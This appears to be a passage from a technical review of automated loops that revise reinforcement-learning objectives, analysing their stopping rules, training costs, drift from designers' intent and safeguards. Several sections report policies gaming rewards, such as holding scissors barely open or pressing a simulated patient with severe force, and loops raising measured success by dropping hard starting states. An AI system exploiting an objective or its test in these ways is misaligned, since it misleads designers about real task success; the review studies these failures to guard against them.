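| Loop | When it stops | What the designer then knows |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL | The predicted success rate passes the threshold, or no plan fits the training results | Either the prediction is high enough or the budgets were too small |
| JIRP | Never, since the main loop has no stopping test | Revisions end eventually, but not when |
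| AutoSpec, pseudocode | Every edge has had one turn | Nothing about the threshold without a further test |
| AutoSpec, main text | The policy is satisfactory | The measured rate is high enough, if the loop ever stops |
| Most reward-code loops | A fixed number of rounds has passed | Which candidate scored best |

ICRL has the clearest argument that revision will end. In each round it trains a subsystem that falls short of its requirement. Once a subsystem has used up its budget, ICRL sets that subsystem's requirement equal to its estimated success rate, so it can no longer fall short. Every round therefore uses some of the remaining budget. With twelve subsystems and ten rounds for each, the labyrinth run could last at most 120 rounds, or six million training steps.

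The published pseudocode has a small gap when the predicted success rate is exactly 0.95. The loop continues while the rate is *at most* 0.95, but the planning problem accepts a plan that achieves 0.95. If a route's only subsystem had used up its budget and succeeded in 285 of 300 rollouts, ICRL would neither stop nor report failure. Changing "at most" to "less than" in the loop condition fixes this.

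When ICRL fails, it returns "Problem is infeasible", but this means only that no plan fits the current estimates and training budgets. A longer run or a better learner might make the same task feasible. The designer could also loosen the requirement by raising δ, although the paper suggests lowering it, which is a mistake.

**JIRP** revises its reward machine only a finite number of times. The proof by Xu and colleagues has three steps:

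1. Each new machine must reproduce every stored counterexample, including those that defeated earlier machines, so no machine ever returns.
2. The true machine also reproduces every counterexample. Since JIRP always picks the smallest machine that does so, its machines are never larger than the true one.
3. There are only finitely many machines up to that size, so the revisions must end.

The third step also needs the assumption that JIRP uses only reward values it has observed. Rewards can be any real number, so without this assumption there are infinitely many machines of a given size. Even with it, four states, eight possible labels and two reward values give (4 × 2)^(4 × 8), or about 8 × 10²⁸, ways to fill in the machine's rules. The argument therefore proves that revisions end but gives no useful estimate of how many there will be.

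The final machine is certain to be correct only if episodes are long enough to expose any remaining error. For an environment with |M| states and a true machine with |A| states, the proof requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1)·(|A| + 1) − 1 steps. That is more than 10³³ steps for a four-state machine and a grid of 108 squares, the size of the office in the experiments. JIRP still learned good policies in the office with episodes of 1,000 steps, but a long period without counterexamples does not prove that the current machine is correct.

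AutoSpec stops if its pseudocode loops over only the edges present at the start. In that case, the eight edges in the 100-room task would allow at most 32 attempted revisions. If AutoSpec also loops over edges it adds along the way, it might never stop, because AddRefine replaces one edge with two, and AutoSpec could split either one again if it is still below the threshold after retraining.

Repeating until the policy is satisfactory, as the main text describes, is not guaranteed to end either. Refinements never make a task more lenient, but a region in a continuous space can shrink any number of times, so ReachRefine could cut a little off the same target in every round. JIRP avoids this because it chooses from a finite set of machines. ReachRefine's pseudocode also returns the graph and the policies without indicating whether they meet the threshold, so the designer has to test them separately.

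Reward-code loops run for a number of rounds fixed in advance, such as the five used for most methods in the BIRD comparison. This makes the amount of work predictable, but the loop stops at the same point whether the last round brought a large improvement or none. The debugging system of Wang and colleagues is an exception because it stops at a success threshold.

### Reporting three outcomes

A loop can avoid most of these ambiguities by setting a budget in advance and reporting one of three results:

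1. **Met.** Fresh rollouts of the final policy, scored against the original specification, give a lower confidence limit of at least p.
2. **Shown infeasible.** An upper bound on the success probability of every policy is below p. The report states the assumptions behind the bound, such as a correct map or a minimum transition probability.
3. **Budget exhausted.** The loop has shown neither. It returns its best policy with a confidence interval, the learning curve and the success rate by starting state.

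Either of the first two claims can be wrong by chance, so the allowed error has to cover both. If the total is 5 percent and each claim gets half, a single test of a 0.99 threshold needs 368 consecutive successes, compared with 299 if one claim had the full 5 percent.

The implication of the second result depends on which task the upper bound describes. A refined task may be infeasible only because of the refinement, in which case the loop should go back to an earlier specification. But if a relaxation that still accepts every successful trajectory is infeasible, so is the original task. Some relaxations can be checked with very little computation. Suppose a robot has 60 steps to reach a target 80 units away and can move at most one unit per step. The task is impossible even without obstacles, so there is no need to train a policy.

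Under this rule, a building with Start sealed off would count as "shown infeasible" after a search through its doors. The 100-room result, about 60 percent against a threshold of 99 percent, would count as "budget exhausted", as would ICRL's "Problem is infeasible" message unless a planner confirmed it. The distinction matters most when the designer is considering relaxing the requirement. The requirement has to change if the task has been shown to be infeasible, but if the budget has only run out, relaxing it might give up something that a longer run or a different learner could have achieved.

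## The cost of learning again after each revision

Most of an outer loop's budget goes on training policies, many of which the loop then discards. Measured in simulator steps, a loop that runs for R rounds costs

C = C₀ + Σ (from r = 1 to R) [K_r·T + M_r·k·L + A_r·T].

C₀ is the cost of learning the original task. In round r, the loop tries K_r candidate revisions and trains a policy for T steps on each. It measures each of M_r policies with k rollouts of L steps. After accepting a revision, it relearns A_r other policies that the change affects.

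The last term is zero for loops that write reward code, because each candidate already has its own policy for the whole task. It is also zero for ICRL, where a new requirement on a subsystem leaves its subtask unchanged. But AutoSpec has to relearn other policies, because redrawing a region changes where some edges start or end.

Step counts often leave out the steps used to measure a policy's success probability. AutoSpec tests each edge policy with 1,000 rollouts. If a rollout lasts 50 steps, the test takes 50,000 steps, about half as many as training. Test steps take less computing time than training steps because the learner isn't updating the policy, but they would take a physical robot just as long.

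### How many policies AutoSpec trains

AutoSpec's pseudocode makes up to four attempts on each failing edge and then runs the base learner on the whole graph again. If the graph has E edges and f of them fail, the number of training runs is at most about

E + f·(4 + E).

For the eight-edge task in the 100-room building, one failing edge leads to up to 20 runs, four lead to up to 56, and eight lead to up to 104. These counts are slightly low because AddRefine and OrRefine each need at least two policies per attempt, and accepted revisions can add edges. However, DiRL may reduce the number of runs by skipping edges that its route search does not need. The pseudocode also relearns the graph when all four attempts have failed and nothing has changed, so skipping that step would be an easy way to reduce the number of runs.

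Ambadkar and colleagues give a much smaller cost:

T_total = T_base + Σ (over refined edges e) T_e.

This formula counts one training run for each refined edge. It leaves out rejected attempts and assumes, contrary to the pseudocode, that AutoSpec retrains only the refined edges.

The reported times fit the formula better. DiRL alone took about 240 seconds for the eight edges, or 30 seconds each. Adding AutoSpec raised the average to 390 seconds, which the paper attributes to four to seven additional edges per seed. At that rate, the extra 150 seconds is enough to learn five policies. The printed procedure would have to learn at least nine more policies for a single repair, even if the first attempt succeeded, which would bring the total to about 510 seconds. The program that produced these times therefore probably did not relearn the whole graph.

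The times may also exclude time spent on rejected attempts. In the fixed 100-room building, AutoSpec used ReachRefine, PastRefine and OrRefine on three different edges. If it tried the operations in the printed order, those three repairs alone would have required learning at least 11 policies.

### Why small tasks may not predict large ones

The paper describes AutoSpec's cost as growing linearly with the number of bottlenecks, and reports that the total was at most twice the baseline in its experiments. The formula implies linear growth, but the pseudocode does not, because it retrains the whole graph with every repair. With 80 edges and 40 failures, the pseudocode would need up to 3,440 training runs, about 61 times as many as with eight edges and four failures.

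Each step can also take longer. In the experiments by Neary and colleagues, training in the gridworld labyrinth took about 25 minutes for 1.5 million steps, or 1,000 steps per second. On the same laptop, the rolling-ball version took about an hour for 800,000 steps, or roughly 220 per second. A physical robot that takes ten actions per second would need about 22 hours to train eight edges for 100,000 steps each, not counting resets between attempts.

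Harder tasks also need more steps per policy. AutoSpec trained its edge policies for 80,000 to 120,000 steps in a world with four state variables and no random slip. The BIRD experiments used 20 million steps per policy for the tasks in which a robot helps a patient.

### ICRL against a single policy

ICRL met the labyrinth's overall requirement in under two million training steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth needed about 30 million. Neary and colleagues warn that this "is not a fair comparison", because ICRL is given the start and end of each subtask in advance. The designer has already divided the labyrinth into rooms, while the single policy has to learn the whole route from a reward at the end.

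The step counts also exclude the 300 rollouts that follow every 50,000 steps of training. At 50 steps per rollout, these would add 15,000 steps to each round, or 30 percent, which is far too little to close a fifteenfold gap.

ICRL saves steps by training only the subsystems that its current plan needs, and by continuing from each subsystem's existing policy. But more than half of the 1.5 million steps in a typical gridworld run went to training for the lava route, which the final plan did not use. Limiting subsystem 4 to 200,000 steps instead of 500,000 would have saved 300,000 steps, but a lower limit risks abandoning a subsystem that only needs more training.

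### Forty policies per search

The standard search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trains 40 policies for one million steps each. The total of 40 million steps is about 50 times as many as training AutoSpec's eight edges once. On the patient-care tasks, each policy trains for 20 million steps, for a total of 800 million. A Meta-World search took a little over five hours on average on eight virtual processors, and a humanoid search took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Each search also used an average of about 130 language-model calls and 1.5 million tokens (pieces of text).

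Testing only the selected policy takes far fewer steps than the search. A Meta-World episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the 299 successful rollouts needed to support a 0.99 threshold take at most about 150,000 steps, or 0.4 percent of the steps used in the search. Testing all 40 policies to the same overall standard, with 666 rollouts each, would take up to 13.3 million steps, a third of the number used to train them.

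### Many candidates or many rounds

A fixed number of candidates can go into one large round or many small ones. The BIRD researchers compared these options using Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks, with between 1 and 80 candidates per round. With 16 candidates in total, how they were divided made no visible difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst. The language model's revisions therefore seem to help on tasks that its first attempts do not solve.

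With 80 candidates in total, one round of 80 did about as well as ten rounds of eight, although the single round gave the language model no feedback. Both were within about 0.01 of five rounds of 16 in average success rate. Starting with many candidates and tapering off, or doing the reverse, also made little difference. However, most of the ten tasks were already close to solved, and the comparisons on the three hardest used only 12 pairs of runs, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from feedback.

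The number of rounds has a larger effect on waiting time. With enough computers, all 80 candidates in a single round can train at once, so the search takes about as long as one training run. Ten rounds take about ten times as long, because each round depends on the results of the one before.

Extra training also brought diminishing returns. CARD trained four policies per search, and so used about a tenth of the steps. It scored lower than the other methods, but by less than the researchers expected. They tested CARD only on the Meta-World and standard movement tasks, several of which are easy enough that a first attempt often works.

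### Retraining only the affected edges

A loop that works on a graph can save steps by keeping the policies that a revision does not affect. If AutoSpec redraws M1 in the eight-edge task, it changes the target of Start → M1 and the starting states of M1 → M3, so the revision directly affects two edges. Redrawing M3 directly affects four, because two edges lead into it and two lead out. If PastRefine instead makes a restricted copy of M3 for the edge M3 → M4, the loop needs three new policies, two for the edges into the copy and one for the edge out of it.

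Retraining only the edge that failed may not be enough. In the trap example, the whole gain came from retraining the edge before it. Later edges may also need their success rates measured again, but they need retraining only if those rates have fallen.

AutoSpec's timings are the only direct evidence that selective retraining saves time. Ambadkar and colleagues do not report a run with full relearning, so it is unclear whether selective retraining lowers the final success rate.

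### Starting from the previous policy

A loop can start each new policy from the best one so far, called a warm start, instead of training from scratch. This works well for ICRL because each subsystem's task and reward stay the same from round to round. If a revision changes the reward, the old policy may have learned the wrong behavior.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, address this by mixing the old policy with a random one. Their system, ROSKA, sets the new policy's parameters to

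θ_new = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_random,

where α is the share of the old policy it keeps. The table gives average task scores for a four-legged robot (Ant), a humanoid and a robot hand (ShadowHand).

| Share of old policy kept | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.25 | 7.24 | 9.56 |
| 50% | 11.00 | 8.13 | 15.90 |
| 100% | 11.06 | 6.24 | 21.58 |
| Tuned for each reward | 12.07 | 9.10 | 24.34 |

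Keeping the whole policy more than doubled the robot hand's score but lowered the humanoid's score, and the humanoid's results also varied much more between runs. Huang and colleagues explain that a fully trained policy can lose its ability to change, so it may adapt to a new reward more slowly than an untrained one, or not at all.

The 0 percent row is identical to the paper's results for Eureka, including the standard deviations, so it appears to show Eureka rather than ROSKA without warm starts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from ROSKA's other main change, which is to keep requesting rewards until one beats the current best.

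Finding the right share takes most of ROSKA's training. For each new reward, ROSKA tries 12 values of α and trains for 200 epochs (rounds of policy updates) on each. Over five rounds with six rewards per round, the published settings total 80,300 epochs, including 57,600 to choose α. The paper reports that ROSKA used 89 percent as much training data as Eureka, which matches this total if Eureka trained each of its 30 rewards for 3,000 epochs. A smaller version with 56 percent of the data equaled Eureka on the humanoid and beat it on the robot hand, so warm starts can save training as well as improve results.

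The BIRD experiments are less encouraging about warm starts, which were one of the 26 design choices that showed no clear benefit when the researchers tested them separately. Their two recipes, ERA-U and ERA-S, use warm starts only because they inherited them from RDA.

The trap example shows when starting from the old policy would slow learning. If 80 percent of the old policy's arrivals are in the good part of Mid, a warm start gives the learner many successes to build on. If nearly all its arrivals are in the trap, the learner will rarely reach the rest of Mid, because PPO changes a policy gradually and a fully trained policy tries few new actions. An untrained policy that wanders might find the good part sooner. Training one policy from each starting point doubles the training for that revision but guards against a warm start that keeps ending in the trap.

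Warm starts also make rewards harder to compare across rounds. A reward written in round five may score well because its policy had already been trained for four rounds. If the designer plans to reuse that reward on its own, it needs to be tested by training a new policy from scratch.

### Screening candidates before training

A loop can also reject a bad reward without training on it, as CARD does by testing the reward on stored trajectories. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict form of the test, in which every success must score higher than every failure. The score is the average reward per step, because failed attempts often last longer and could otherwise collect more total reward. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if the ordering is right often enough, with a cutoff of 0.8. If the reward fails, CARD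 skips training and asks the language model for a revision.

This test can catch a reward function that gives a robot arm more reward for hovering beside a button than for pressing it. It doesn't measure whether a reward is easy to learn from, so a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise passes perfectly, however sparse it is. The test also needs stored successes and failures, so CARD always trains on its first reward.

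Sun and colleagues found that CARD matched or beat the other automated methods on 12 robot-arm tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, mainly because it made three requests to the language model instead of 96. A third revision helped on some difficult tasks but considerably lowered performance on two others, so extra rounds can require more computation and produce a worse policy.

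It is less clear how much training the screening itself saves. In the BIRD comparison, CARD generated one reward per round while other methods generated eight, which accounts for nearly all of its tenfold saving. While developing ERA-U, the researchers tried checking that each reward scored an expert demonstration higher than a random policy. This check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so it saved no training. Language models may now write rewards that pass such simple tests almost every time.

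A finer test can rank candidate rewards instead of only rejecting the worst. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that designs rewards for a racing game. It uses a rank correlation to measure how well each reward's ordering of trajectories agrees with known preferences. For example, a reward that orders nine of ten pairs correctly and one incorrectly scores (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The system uses these scores to filter out rewards that may be misaligned, so it trains fewer agents per round.

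### Ending weak training runs early

Some bad rewards can be detected only during training. If a loop trains eight candidate rewards for 200,000 steps each and continues only the best two to one million, it uses 3.2 million steps instead of the eight million needed to train all eight that long. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly chooses which candidate to continue. It keeps a separate policy for each reward, trains one of them a little more, measures it on the real task, and uses the results so far to decide which to train next. It matched rewards written by experts with up to eight times less computation.

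A reward can work quickly at first and then stall, while a slower one would have done better in the end. Zhang and colleagues point out this risk and compare selection rules that explore to different degrees. However, their theoretical guarantee assumes that the best reward has the highest cumulative performance at every stage of training, which rules out this case. Neglecting edges that show little progress creates a similar risk in LSTS.

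## How revision can drift from the intended goal

Revision causes drift when it widens the gap between what the objective rewards and what the designer intended. AutoSpec is supposed to prevent this by making only sound refinements, so that a policy for the refined task also performs the original one. The argument that this is safe depends on three premises:

1. The original specification captures what the designer intended.
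2. Every trajectory that satisfies the revised specification also satisfies the original.
3. The loop measures success from the original starting conditions.

If all three are true, a policy that meets its threshold on the revised task does what the designer wanted at least as often as the threshold requires. Otherwise, the measured success rate can rise while the robot gets worse at the intended task.

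### Omissions survive every refinement

In the parcel example, the designer's formula mentions only locations, and nothing requires a refinement to add the delivery.

A sound refinement can even remove deliveries that were happening by luck. Suppose the parcels hang on a rack beside the shortest route, and the robot collects one whenever it drives past. The first policy takes that route, reaching Goal with a parcel in 60 percent of runs and crashing into the rack in the rest. AvoidRefine marks the area around the rack as unsafe, so the next policy takes a detour. It reaches Goal in 95 percent of runs, which raises the satisfaction probability from 0.60 to 0.95, but it never delivers a parcel.

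*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) explains why a written objective can't be trusted on matters the designer never considered. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with only those kinds of terrain. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, and drives through it.

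Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Suppose the designer chooses reward weights w̃ while thinking of an environment M̃, and her true preferences have weights w\*. The model assumes that she is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behavior in that environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β·E[w\*·φ(ξ)]).

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of steps on grass. The expectation is over the trajectories that a robot with reward w̃ would follow in M̃, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. If M̃ has no lava, every trajectory has a lava count of zero, so the true lava weight has no effect on the formula. Seeing Alice's reward should therefore leave the robot as uncertain about the lava weight as it was before.

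In tests on small grid maps, a robot that reasoned this way and planned cautiously went around the lava. But a robot this cautious may also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless.

AutoSpec does not model such uncertainty, because it treats the formula as complete. Its rollouts also come from the policy's training environment, so if that environment has no lava, no number of refinements will add a rule about lava.

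### Revisions that do not imply the original

The second premise is false for relaxed tasks and rewritten rewards, and it can be false for OrRefine too, as the task with the ramp and the water showed.

Small relaxations also add up. If a loop extends a 60-step deadline by 10 percent in each of five rounds, the final deadline is about 97 steps. A loop that compares each version only with the one before it would not detect that the deadline has grown by more than half.

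When a loop both relaxes and refines the task, a policy's success rate on the new task can be higher or lower than its rate on the original. Suppose the loop extends the deadline and then shrinks the target region. Some trajectories now pass only the new task because they reach the target after the original deadline, and others pass only the original task because they stop in the part of the target that the loop removed.

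Reward code does not define a set of accepted trajectories, so there is no logical implication to check between the original reward and a rewritten one. Experiments are needed to test whether the rewritten reward still serves the original purpose.

### Narrower starting conditions

A loop can also raise its reported success rate by leaving out difficult starting states. Let R be the set of starting states that remain in the test. The success rate for the original task is

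Pr(success) = Pr(R)·Pr(success | start in R) + (1 − Pr(R))·Pr(success | start outside R).

A test that begins every rollout in a restricted set of starting positions, R, measures only the success rate from R. Suppose 80 percent of runs start in easy positions, where the policy succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the rest start in hard positions, where it succeeds 50 percent of the time. The overall success rate is 86 percent. The revision loop then drops the hard positions from both training and testing, leaving only the easy ones in R. Success from the easy positions rises to 98 percent, but without practice, success from the hard ones falls to 20 percent. The measured success rate is therefore 98 percent, although the true overall rate has fallen to about 82 percent.

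PastRefine could cause this error at the initial vertex of an abstract graph. Ambadkar and colleagues define that vertex's region as exactly the set of states in which the environment can start a run. PastRefine makes a narrower copy of a vertex and gives the copy the same incoming edges, but the initial vertex has no incoming edges. The software then has two options:

- **Keep the old initial vertex.** No path leads to the copy, so the robot can't use the repaired edge. If the task has no other first edge, it becomes impossible.
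- **Make the copy the new initial vertex.** The graph no longer fits the definition, because the environment will still start some runs outside the copy's region.

Both results are refinements, since neither accepts a trajectory that the original rejects. The second is dangerous because the n-rooms simulator samples each edge's starting positions from its source region. After the change, the edge could pass only because the test skips the harder positions.

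The pseudocode does not exempt the initial vertex from PastRefine, but the published test is not an example of this error. The main text describes a "starting region" with states that cannot reach the goal, but the appendix shows that the region was Mid, an intermediate stop.

If a loop narrows the starting region to R, the designer can still get a valid lower bound on the success probability over the original starts by multiplying the rate measured in R by the share of original starts in R. With a rate of 0.98 and a threshold of 0.95, R would have to contain at least 97 percent of the original starts.

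### Weaknesses that become requirements

A refinement can be sound no matter how many of the originally allowed behaviors it rules out, so even a specification that nothing satisfies is a sound refinement. A success rate of zero would reveal that extreme case, but the loss of fewer behaviors could easily go undetected.

AutoSpec draws its new regions from the rollouts of a policy that has just failed, so it can build that policy's limitations into the revised objective. Suppose a loading bay has two docks and the first policy has learned to reach only one. ReachRefine then removes the other dock from the target. The next policy gets no reward for using that dock, and if a truck later blocks the remaining one, the robot will fail a task it could have completed under the original formula.

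AvoidRefine has a similar effect when it closes off a doorway that a better policy could have driven through.

These losses can accumulate because a refinement never restores what an earlier one removed. If each of five rounds keeps 90 percent of the target region left by the previous round, about 59 percent of the original region remains. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that AutoSpec may not find the best possible boundaries for its regions.

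### Experts who revised rewards by hand

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied what happens when people carry out the outer loop themselves. They used a simple grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this game has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

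The first experiment tested whether a reward function that works for one learner also works for another. Ten agents were trained with each of 5,196 reward functions, and the training was then repeated with different learner settings. The resulting rankings of the reward functions were compared using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of only 0.07, and no change of settings gave more than 0.12. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

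One reward had a total score of 232,055 over 5,000 episodes with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with A2C. This was an extreme case picked from many, so luck had probably exaggerated the difference. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000, still a large gap.

The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Participants tried about four different rewards each. Two results stand out:

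- **Overfitting.** Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted it. This means that one of their earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.
- **Wrong task.** Sixteen of the 30 final rewards (53 percent) led to the wrong optimal behavior in at least one layout of the game.

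One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 point for being neither, and negative rewards for the other two states. These rewards seem to rank the four states reasonably, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 points per step and avoids the penalty for being hungry and thirsty at once. Booth and colleagues found that most participants judged each state separately in this way and paid little attention to how rewards add up over time.

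The 68 percent figure may be too high. An earlier reward counted as clearly better if it gained 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, which is only four steps per 200-step episode. With about three earlier rewards and three algorithms, each participant had roughly nine chances to meet that threshold, and some could have met it by luck. The study also had no comparison group required to keep its first reward, so it does not show that revision caused the mistakes. It covers one game, and all but one of the participants were students.

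Automatic loops still face the same risk, since most of them revise an objective using results from a single base learner. The first experiment is the stronger evidence because it involved thousands of rewards and did not depend on anyone's design skill.

### Rewards that improve without getting closer to the reference

The BIRD researchers measured whether rounds of revision bring a language model's reward closer to the environment's own reference reward. Their measure, called EPIC, first removes differences that come only from potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

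D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A distance of 0 means the two rewards lead to the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7. The test covered four methods (Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo system), with five rounds and ten repetitions on each of 14 tasks.

On the ten robot-arm tasks, the distance from the reference reward started at about 0.2 for three of the methods and 0.3 for the Gran Turismo system, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The language models' initial rewards were therefore fairly similar to the reference. During revision, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by up to 0.06. Among the 40 combinations of method and task, it rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in one, whereas chance alone would produce about two significant changes.

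On the four simulated-movement tasks, Eureka moved 0.06 away from the reference and RDA moved 0.08 away, while the Gran Turismo system did not move. CARD moved 0.10 closer, mainly because its first rewards for two of the tasks were little better than random.

A reward's distance from the reference had almost no correlation with the benchmark score, so a reward could move away from the reference and still produce a better policy. This is expected when a reward's purpose is to help a particular learner. Distance from the reference therefore does not show that the rewards moved away from what the designers wanted.

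The sample of transitions also came from policies that already did the task well, so it can only be used to compare the rewards on good behavior. An exploit usually takes the robot to states outside that sample, where two rewards that agree on good behavior can differ greatly.

### High scores for strange behavior

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers also watched 257 video clips of trained policies from 22 tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behavior looked.

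| Tasks | Clips | Correlation between completion ratings and score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 |
| Simulated movement | 41 | 0.57 |
| Patient care | 70 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 0.26 |

The scores predicted the ratings well on the robot-arm tasks but poorly on the humanoid tasks. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward for walking or crawling, yet the raters found all nine unnatural. Some made the robot flail wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backward and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies, so the fault was in the reference reward.

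In the most worrying example, a robot that scratched a simulated patient's itch also earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this would cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they were evidently not enough to prevent this.

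On these tasks, most of the methods used the reference reward to choose among candidates. The searches found candidates that scored well on it, but the reward left out part of what people wanted. A logical formula with the same omission would have the same problem, even if every revision were sound.

Replacing the score with a vision-language judge does not solve this. For low-scoring policies, the judge differed from the benchmark score by about as much as the human raters did. For high-scoring policies, the judge's average difference nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' stayed near 0.23. Flaws in the score may explain some of the judge's difference, but the increase suggests that a judge becomes less reliable as policies improve.

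The study is small, and both raters were co-authors. Their ratings correlated less on naturalness (0.54, from 17 shared clips) than on completion (0.83, from 24). Of the 75 clips they rated as mostly complete, 11 looked very unnatural, but this 15 percent is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs, because the researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores. They also did not compare early rounds with late ones, so the ratings show a gap between scores and intentions but not that revision widened it.

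### How often generated rewards are gamed

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often policies exploit rewards written by language models, based on rewards from Eureka and a related system, URDP, on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. In one task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for how far open the scissors were. The policy held them slightly open and collected reward without finishing the task.

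By one count, policies gamed 10.4 percent of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7 percent of URDP's, earning high reward while failing the task. Another 21.2 percent of Eureka's and 12.6 percent of URDP's gave no useful learning signal.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The paper's table omits how many rewards they cover and how high a reward had to be to count as gamed. The paper also promotes a rival method, which creates an incentive to emphasize the failures of existing ones.

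The figures also cover all generated rewards, including those that a search would reject. Eureka ranks rewards by how well their policies do the task, so a reward that a policy can earn without opening the scissors would rank low. Most gamed rewards of this kind waste training time without affecting the final choice. The greater danger is a policy that also scores well on the ranking measure without doing the task as intended, as the backward-hopping humanoid did, and these percentages do not count such cases.

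### Safeguards and their limits

The most useful safeguard is a test of the original task that the revision loop cannot change. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. A designer who specifies the task with a formula can do the same by storing the original specification, its threshold and the code that checks it, and letting the loop revise only a copy. The designer can then measure how often the final policy satisfies the original specification by scoring fresh rollouts against it.

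This test should stay out of the search. If the loop uses it to choose among many policies, some will pass by luck, as with AutoSpec's repeated attempts on one edge. The test also can't detect an omission, because the empty-handed robot passes it every time.

The test also needs the original distribution of starting states, which it can get by drawing starts from the environment's own reset function instead of from a region in the revised graph. Reporting the success rate separately for states the loop has excluded would show whether they were impossible or only difficult.

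#### Training a second learner

Training a second algorithm on the final objective can show whether the objective suits only the first algorithm. This adds one training run to a BIRD search that has already trained 40 policies. Overfitting the objective to the first algorithm does no harm if the designer plans to use only the existing policy and that policy passes the original test. The overfitting matters when someone wants to reuse the objective with a newer algorithm or a different robot.

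A poor result is hard to interpret because the second algorithm may be weaker or need different settings. Even if it does well, the objective could still have a loophole that both algorithms exploit, for example by learning to hop backward.

#### Keeping a log of revisions

A log of revisions can reveal gradual changes that are not obvious in any single round. Each entry should include the evidence that prompted the revision, whether the revision is a refinement, a relaxation or neither, and the policy's success rate on the original task. It should also compare the current objective with the first version, for example by giving the total extension of a deadline or the share of a target region that remains. In the earlier example, the log would show that the deadline had grown from 60 steps to 97.

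A log of revisions lets the designer undo a bad one, though it does not prevent it. If success on the revised task rises in round four while success on the original task falls, the designer can restore the objective from round three.

#### Human review

People can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. In the BIRD study, people found inaccurate task descriptions. They also found that some camera angles hid the outcome the vision-language judge was supposed to assess, so the researchers made new videos.

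Reviewers need more than video when it doesn't show the important quantities. On the patient-care tasks, the raters gave an average completion rating of 0.45, while the average benchmark score was 0.24, because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. A graph of contact force would have made the 3-kilonewton push obvious. Reviewers' confidence is also a weak guide to which ratings to recheck, since low-confidence ratings in this study were no less accurate than medium-confidence ones.

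When a review reveals an omission, the designer has to correct the original specification as well as the current one. For example, if the scratching robot needs a force limit, the designer must add it to the stored test and retest the policies that passed the old version.

#### Agreement with human rankings

A designer can also ask people to compare pairs of trajectories and check whether the objective ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which works even if people have ranked only some of the trajectories. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's correlation:

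σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only for the person. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

This measure can detect the missing parcel. Suppose a person compares ten pairs of runs. In six pairs, one run delivers the parcel and the other never reaches Goal, and the person and the formula both prefer the delivery. In the other four, both runs reach Goal but only one brings the parcel. The person prefers the delivery but the formula gives both runs equal scores, and from these ties the designer can see that the formula leaves out the parcel. Here P = 6, Q = 0, X₀ = 4 and Y₀ = 0, which gives a coefficient of about 0.77.

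Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw an expert's preferences for 15 pairs of clips and the total reward that their own weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The six also reported a workload about 30 percent lower.

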